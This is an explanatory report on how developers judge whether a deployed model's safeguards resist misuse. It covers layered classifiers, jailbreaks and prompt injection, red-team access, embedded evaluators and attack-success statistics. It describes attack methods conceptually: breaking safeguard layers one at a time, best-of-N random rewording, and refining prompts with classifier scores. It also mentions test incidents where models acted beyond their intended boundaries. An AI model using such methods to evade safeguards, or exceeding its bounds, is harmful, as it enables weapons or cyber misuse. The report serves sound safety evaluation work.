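# Who decides how much adversarial robustness is enough for a deployed AI model

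## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the decision to release a model

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model's safeguards hold against someone deliberately trying to defeat them. Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can now give real help with building biological or chemical weapons, or with breaking into well-protected computer networks. Uplift is the specialist term for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Where the uplift could be dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop misuse, from training the model to refuse certain requests to closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

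Safeguards make misuse harder, but so far none has made it impossible. Davies (2025) reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that in two years of attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, his team had broken through the safeguards of every model it had tried. Developers release such models anyway because the same abilities are useful to many people, so someone has to decide how much resistance to misuse is enough.

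### One request, several layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the Astra model, lists improving a method for growing a toxin among the kinds of laboratory help that the company restricts for the general public.

The first obstacle to a jailbreak is the model's own training. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding it for refusing. This training doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so a rephrased request, or one broken into innocent-looking steps, can still draw out the answer. OpenAI tested refusal training alone, using a fixed set of attack prompts with no other safeguards running. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models had written those prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models,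 so Sol would fail far less often in ordinary use. Its low score still shows that refusal training may offer little protection against prompts designed to defeat it.

Developers surround the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks the request. In OpenAI's design, a fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of help involved and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) on all traffic, and a separate classifier model examines whatever the probe flags. Using two steps saves money because the expensive check runs on only a small part of the traffic.

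An output classifier checks the answer in the same way. If Astra's activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check blocks or clears it. When a request to Fable is flagged, Anthropic instead sends it to an older, weaker Claude model and shows the user that model's answer with a notice.

The remaining layers work more slowly. Automated systems do most of the reviewing, sometimes with human reviewers, and look through past traffic for patterns that can't be seen in a single message. To make this possible, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. If the user asking about toxins keeps trying, OpenAI may move the account to a stricter version of the model, invite its owner to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

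The American policy group ARI calculates in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* that five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only 0.001%, since 0.1 multiplied by itself five times is 0.00001. As ARI notes, this holds only if the layers fail independently. If all five missed the same 10% of attacks, they would be no better than one layer. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because a disguise that makes a request look innocent to the model may well fool the classifiers too. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap.

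### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain, although studies set the exact cut-off differently. Davies describes it as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a real project would take. For biological weapons, OpenAI likewise hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. This reasoning is weaker in cybersecurity, where, as Anthropic points out in a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, one output can be serious by itself if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software.

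Safeguards for dangerous capabilities have to withstand adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change their attack in response. Somebody who copies a prompt from a web forum tests those safeguards very little. The attack budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and access an attacker has available. OpenAI includes the budget in the scoring of one of its tests: the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A model's score can only fall or stay level as n grows, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the budget.

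The residual jailbreak rate is the success rate of jailbreaks when every safeguard is on. It comes closest to what a person deciding on release would want to know, but it is easy to confuse with other measures. The refusal figures for Astra and Sol above, for example, describe the models without their classifiers and don't account for attackers who would change tactics after the first refusal.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file. An AI agent working for an innocent user then follows them, perhaps by sending the user's data to a stranger. OpenAI calls this indirect injection, and also uses "direct" injection for users who try to override a developer's instructions. On 1,810 indirect injection attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts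 would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The defences only partly overlap with those against jailbreaks, since banning the user's account, for example, would punish the victim of a prompt injection rather than the attacker.

### Why "no jailbreaks" does not work as a criterion

No developer expects to meet a rule that a model can be released only when nobody can jailbreak it. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model, and OpenAI considers it likely that every model built on deep learning has some universal jailbreaks. Mathematical proofs also show that filters have limits that engineering can't remove. A developer could respond by keeping its most capable models from the public. Anthropic did this for a while, starting in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability,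 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. But its condition for a wider release was safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, a much lower standard than perfect safeguards.

No one could verify that the rule had been met, either. A search that finds nothing may have been too short or too strict about what counted as a finding. Before Astra's release, four private companies that attack models professionally found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI then patched the jailbreaks.

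People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Under a rule of "no jailbreaks", whether the model stayed on the market would depend on how the term was defined.

The bigger problem with a "no jailbreaks" rule is that it ignores how hard a model is to jailbreak. Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for the second. Both models fail the rule, but the second would deter many people whom the first would not. Developers have therefore settled on a more modest aim. Anthropic wants any remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be so slow and costly that it can detect and stop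 them before anyone uses them at scale. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how slow and costly jailbreaks must be.

### What a stricter setting costs

Developers have to weigh resistance to attacks against the harmless requests that a stricter safeguard would block. A classifier in effect gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means it misses fewer attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, or false positives. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false positive rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented case where one request in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one.

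Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it wider than in any earlier launch. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless requests and gains little. The margin also affected ordinary users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" initially sent a user to the weaker model, though Fable soon answered it normally. Across all subjects, the safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure doesn't show which users were affected.

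Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Beneficial and harmful biology research often look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what was harmless, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still of no use for professional drug development.

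Security staff have the same problem, since testing a company's defences involves most of the steps of attacking it. Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that call for such an exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders.

An outside test of Astra gives some idea of the trade-off between blocking dangerous requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its safeguards on, using two lists of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. So the share of dangerous requests that got an answer roughly halved, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to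 almost 5%. These results don't establish a fixed trade-off, because the two models differ in more than strictness and SecureBio has cautioned that the answers that get through vary in how risky they are.

Money and time also affect the decision. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, explains that every check uses computing power and delays the answer; a smaller classifier is cheaper to run but tends to be less accurate. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow, and they have to read people's private conversations. Better classifiers can ease the trade-off, as the August update did, but building them takes time. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

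### Four decisions, and who has a say in them

"Is it robust enough?" can mean four different things, depending on what the developer is about to do. The most demanding case is general release, where the safeguards must hold against anyone who can open an account. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an advisory group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

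A developer can also release a model only to selected users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI similarly held back Astra's most advanced hacking abilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers to get them included the US government. With this kind of release, preventing misuse depends less on classifiers and more on whether the developer has vetted the right people and whether a thief could take over one of their accounts.

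After a model is released, it can still be patched or withdrawn. A patch fixes a particular vulnerability but often makes the model less useful to harmless users. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new Fable 5 classifier that stops one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Withdrawal takes the model away from everyone, including legitimate users, as happened with Fable 5 for some weeks that month. Both remedies depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, they can remove the guardrails and no one can recall the copies, so the decision to release the weights can't be reversed.

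The developer makes most of these decisions, but others can put pressure on it. Outside testers, including government institutes and private companies, supply evidence that is hard for a developer to ignore, though they usually cannot stop a launch. Customers can complain or leave. Fortune (2026) reports that after an outcry over a hidden Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with building AI models, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, while warning of more false positives. A government can test a model before release or restrict it afterwards, as the United States did with Fable 5. Courts usually get involved last, after someone has been harmed, when a judge or jury must decide whether the developer took enough care.

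## Red teaming: who attacks the model, with what access and for how long

Most of the evidence about a model's safeguards comes from red teaming, in which people or programs working for the model's defenders attack it. Before they start, somebody has to decide which tasks count as forbidden, what the testers may see, how long they get and when they stop. Those choices can make the same model look strong or weak, so a result means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

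### Which tasks, and what counts as success

A test starts with a list of things the model shouldn't help with and a rule for deciding whether it helped. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to make such tests more uniform. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, its safeguards team proposes five principles that together form a plan for an assessment. UK AISI also wrote a template of questions for developers, hoping they would measure safeguards and present the results to outsiders in more standard ways.

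The choice of tasks can change which defence looks best. In *STACK*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, UK AISI and others, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) guarded an open model with several classifiers and ran the same three ready-made attacks on two lists of requests. One list has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, hate and disinformation, while the other, ClearHarm, has only requests that a model can't fulfil without giving out information that could cause severe harm. Most of the classifiers did worse on ClearHarm, but the best one blocked every attack on ClearHarm and missed some on the milder list. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the most effective attack works by making a request look respectable, which is easier when the subject has innocent uses. A developer who reported only one of the lists could have made a classifier look stronger or weaker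 without stating anything false.

Success rates also depend on the grading rule. In that study, a language model graded the answers, and only those it rated as maximally harmful counted as successes. Also counting vague or partly wrong answers would have produced a higher rate from the same transcripts. Deciding whether an answer would really help somebody build a weapon takes expertise that few security testers have. The American digital-rights group CDT (2024) therefore urged the US government to recommend including subject experts on red teams. It also wanted the teams to learn common ways to bypass safeguards and to attack models in realistic deployment settings.

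### What the testers can see

In the simplest arrangement, testers get an ordinary account and face the same safeguards as any user. But if they get nothing harmful out of the model, they can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model couldn't have produced anything harmful anyway.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis published by FAR.AI, compares two models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so their refusals looked about equally good. But on harmless questions chosen to measure related knowledge, o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini about 45%, so anyone who got past the refusals would have gained more from o1 than from Gemini. The researchers had to use harmless questions as a stand-in because they had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

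Some outside testers get versions of a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology and cybersecurity testers working on models both with and without safety measures. CyberScoop reported that for an exercise between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models stripped of guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Testers with this much access can switch off the safeguards one at a time to find out which ones stop attacks. If almost all the resistance comes from one classifier, a single flaw in it could let attackers get past the whole system.

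Anthropic has also let government red teams see its classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. An ordinary user learns only that the system blocked a request, but a tester who sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after rewording a request knows the change helped, even if the system blocked both versions. Anthropic reports that the scores helped testers refine their attacks and find weaknesses faster.

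A weakness that testers find this way may look worse than it is, since outside attackers don't have the scores. But a red team may have only a few weeks, while there are more attackers after launch and they have as long as the model stays in service. Extra access partly makes up for the shortage of time, and probably helps explain why OpenAI's own searches found more in Astra than the outside companies did.

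Testing a model with its safeguards lowered can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents during cybersecurity tests in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed the incidents to both the testing set-up and the models' growing abilities. Developers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to be careful about who gets this kind of access.

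### Attacking one layer at a time

ARI's calculation about stacked layers is based on each attack being a single attempt against all of them at once. An attacker who can work on the layers separately does much better. Suppose that each of three layers independently lets through one random attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million attempts on average (100 × 100 × 100). An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and can keep whatever got past the earlier ones, needs about 300 (100 + 100 + 100).

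McKenzie and colleagues tested this idea on their best pipeline, a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. None of the ready-made attacks got through on ClearHarm, even though the researchers ran each attack repeatedly on every request and counted it as a success if any run worked. They then developed an attack on each layer in turn, and the combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. They assumed that the attacker couldn't look inside any layer but could tell which one had blocked a request, and they note that the public interface to Claude Opus 4 provided that information at the time.

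In a harder version of the test, the researchers prepared the whole attack on their own substitute pipeline and then used it on the target without practicing on it. The attack still succeeded on 33% of the requests. Hiding which layer blocked a request may well slow attackers down, but this result suggests that some can succeed without knowing this. The two figures come from different versions of the attack, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much hiding the layer would help.

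The experiment favoured the defence in that the researchers set the classifiers to reject 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most products. A more usable setting would have let more attacks through. But the pipeline also had no account bans and no review of past traffic, which helped the attack. Somebody practising on a commercial service would send many blocked requests and might lose the account. So 71% isn't an estimate for any product on sale. The difference between 0% and 71% on the same defence is more useful, because it shows that testers who stopped after the ready-made attacks would have missed the weakness entirely.

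### Time, stopping and the retest

Time limits can also mislead. McKenzie and colleagues accept that a time-limited exercise with human testers may be a good guide to attackers of low or medium skill, but warn that it "could severely overestimate system security". Testers given two hours would have broken the first of the two models Davies compared and passed the second. Anthropic reports that single evaluations have value, but that outside teams find more complex weaknesses when they work with a system for a long time. At critical points it has kept in daily contact with the government testers.

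The rule for when to stop testing affects what conclusions the results can support. A team that stops at its first serious jailbreak has shown that one exists, but it has little idea how many others there are. Stopping after a fixed number of hours makes it easier to compare models, as long as the testers are equally skilled and have the same access. If the team stops on launch day, the length of the test depends on how late the developer finished the model. A useful report has to give the hours, the access and the stopping rule along with the findings, because readers can't work them out from a success rate.

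After the developer fixes a weakness, somebody has to test again. Rerunning the original prompts shows only whether those prompts still work, so the testers need to be free to adapt the attack to the fix. They should also rerun a set of harmless requests, since fixes often block more of those, as the June patch to Fable 5 did. Retesting matters even when nobody has found a flaw, because outside testers may have attacked a prototype. If the developer later changes a classifier or its threshold, the earlier result no longer describes the system customers will use.

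### Who does the testing

A developer's in-house team can see everything and start at once. But it works for the people who want to launch the model, and it may share their assumptions about where the model is weak. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason to bring in outsiders.

Private testing companies bring fresh methods, but the developer is their client. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a contractor may still be lenient in the hope of another contract. OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to check its methods instead of running their own tests. Before it released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst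 case. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so OpenAI had outsiders review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response.

Government institutes don't need a developer's business, but UK AISI depends on developers for access. It credits its results partly to the non-public tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI shared. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with both companies that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The public may learn little from this kind of testing. techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods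 confidential to prevent gaming, and would publish only selected results, which it didn't intend to mark a system as safe or unsafe.

Rival companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 (VentureBeat, *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). A rival has the skills and the computing power, but it competes for the same customers, and the arrangement lasts only while both sides find it useful.

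### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some dangers arise while the company is still using the model internally. Other dangers depend on the company's own procedures, which a tester with an ordinary account never sees.

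On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

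OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
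|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
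| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments; no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce's full, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

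Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

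Most of this work concerns models that misbehave on their own initiative, and only a little of it concerns users who jailbreak them. The clearest exception is the contract described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), under which the consulting firm Accenture will attack Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. For decisions about robustness to jailbreaks, the embedded programmes so far matter mainly as precedents for access and publication. Access alone doesn't guarantee a good test. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Other researchers may find it hard to repeat a test that depended on one company's private systems.

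### Disputes over independence, publication and deadlines

In all these embedded arrangements the developer chose the testers. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on those grounds, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. In its favour, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any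 company's involvement. Such assessments don't need a developer's permission, but they are possible only for models the public can already use.

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. A firm of Accenture's size can lose one client more easily than a small laboratory can, but Anthropic is still paying for its own evaluation.

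People also disagree about whether testers must be able to publish results that embarrass the developer. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treat the outputs of unreleased models and even the contract's terms as confidential. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether a missing report meant that the testers found nothing or that OpenAI withheld approval. OpenAI replies that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists several reports published after such a review. A company with such powers may also choose not to use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or cut any part of it, but cut nothing, and that they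 changed none of their conclusions.

The developers' case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most other findings, because a full report would show attackers what to do. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, and it offers evaluators deep access as a substitute for full disclosure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Neither argument requires hiding that a model failed a test. Testers could publish the severity of a jailbreak and the conditions of the test, and withhold the technique. They could also say whether the omissions matter to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents used inside four large developers,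 opens by stating that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The remaining dispute is about launch deadlines. A deadline doesn't invalidate a jailbreak that testers have already found, but it weakens a clean result, for the reason McKenzie and colleagues give about time limits. Apollo Research also warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. A test that ends the day before launch risks both problems, since nobody has time to act on a bad result without delaying the release. OpenAI tries to ease the time pressure by giving some outside evaluators early versions of its models, as it has done since GPT-4. That gives them time to learn how a model behaves, but if the safeguards change late, the final version still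 needs its own test.

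## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that succeed under stated conditions. Testers use it to compare models, defences and attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because studies usually count requests rather than attacks. Testers try to get a model to answer each harmful request on a list, then report the share for which they succeeded. The percentage therefore depends on the list, the attacks, how many times the testers tried, and who decided whether an answer was harmful.

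Some lists contain requests that hardly anyone would call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests written for an earlier study to violate AI companies' usage policies. One is a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Models in the earlier study answered between 31% and 52% of the list without any jailbreak, which shows little about how safe they were. *ClearHarm*, the stricter list that McKenzie and colleagues used, was built partly because older lists include requests for things a developer may want its model to provide, such as medical advice.

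The mix of subjects in a test affects the measured success rate, even when every request is plainly dangerous. Arena, an American company that ranks AI models, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in 18.9% of runs involving fraud and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. The same models would have had a higher overall rate if more of the requests had involved fraud.

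The choice of attack can matter far more. In tests of ten older commercial models, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* found that direct requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 33.8% of the time, while one class of jailbreak succeeded 86.0% of the time. A stronger attack can also raise some models' rates more than others. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested each model with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

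### From one attempt to many

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The comparison used the most harmful of 392 answers per request for the new method, but only a single answer per request for the older one.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

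They also sent the 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an old open model. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's answers set to vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts clearly account for much of a jailbreak method's success.

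The formula works for a single request. Across a list of requests, the result also depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose two models both give a harmful answer in 1% of single attempts. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of working each time. In the second, 1% of requests always work and the rest never do. Both models would score about 1% on a test with one attempt per request, so the test wouldn't reveal the difference. With more attempts per request, the share of the list that the first model has answered rises to almost 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500, while the second model's share stays at 1%.

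A patient attacker can get almost anything out of the first model. With the second, most attackers get nothing however long they try, and the developer can look for the weak spots and fix them. The second model isn't necessarily safe, though, because the 1% of requests that succeed might include the most dangerous ones on the list.

Real models fall between these extremes. Arena ran each request five times on each model. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, and they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of requests. The second figure is about halfway between 44.2%, which it would have been if the same requests had worked every time, and about 95%, which it would have been if every request had been equally likely to work.

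These two cases set limits on the share of requests a model will answer within k attempts, given a published average single-attempt rate p. If the attempts are independent, the share is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, because any variation in the success rate between requests lowers it. The share is always at least p. With 100 attempts, the gap between these limits is often very large, and only a test that repeats the same requests can narrow it.

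### What a clean result shows

If all n independent attacks fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no success when the true success rate is p, equal to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

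After 300 attempts without a success, a tester can claim only that the success rate is under about 1%. By the formula above, a rate just under 1% would still give a persistent user better than even odds of succeeding within 100 tries. To claim a rate under 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 attempts without a success.

Even that assumes that each of the 300 attempts adds new evidence. A team that tries 30 requests ten times each has made 300 attempts, but if the model resembles the second of the two imaginary ones, the repeats add nothing and the bound is closer to 10%. In the extreme case, the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same reply, so only the first attempt provides evidence. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that nearly all the responses differed.

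The rule of three is unreliable against an adaptive attacker because it treats attempts as random draws from one fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker studies each refusal, keeps what helped and drops the rest, so their attacks improve and 300 failures don't limit the 301st attempt's chance of success. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, a bound calculated from the failed ready-made attacks would have been correct for ready-made attacks but useless for predicting the 71% success rate of the attack they built layer by layer. More ready-made attempts would have made the bound tighter and more misleading. This is one reason some testers instead estimate the cost of finding a working jailbreak, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

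### Predicting large attacks from small tests

Attackers may make far more attempts than testers can run, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an automated attack that makes random changes to a harmful request and keeps sending new versions until one works. Across many models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed the curve −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted for each model. On this curve, the success rate approaches 100% as N grows. The fitted curve let the researchers forecast results with a tenth of the samples.

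The share of requests still unanswered shrinks by a smaller proportion with each new attempt, because the easy requests succeed first and the harder ones remain. If every request were equally hard, that proportion would stay the same. The trials in the 2024 data also weren't fully independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which reanalysed the data, explains that the attack sent its attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 tries. The paper's two methods of estimating the exponent b gave results that differed more on these data than on another set in which every attempt was independent.

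Developers also want to know how bad the worst request will be once millions of people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. They then took the ten highest values and extended the trend to a larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for spotting a problem early but imprecise for setting a limit, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. In tests of the worst query, their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An AI model following fixed instructions generated all the queries, so the forecasts covered only attackers who don't adapt.

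Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the attack success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. Other researchers had reported that the success rate rises faster at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in the test, since no harder prompts remain to slow the rise once an attack has succeeded on the hardest one. Biroli's alternative model describes how difficulty varies between prompts. Its predictions held up at 10,000 attempts after it was fitted on up to 100.

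The fitted values show why variation in prompt difficulty matters. A typical prompt worked in about 5% of attempts on Gemma-2-9B and about 6% on Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. Biroli had tuned the attack separately for each model to get similar rates, so these figures don't show which model is more robust. But difficulty varied far more on Llama. For a prompt two standard deviations harder than the typical one, the fitted values imply that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 71% on Gemma and 14% on Llama.

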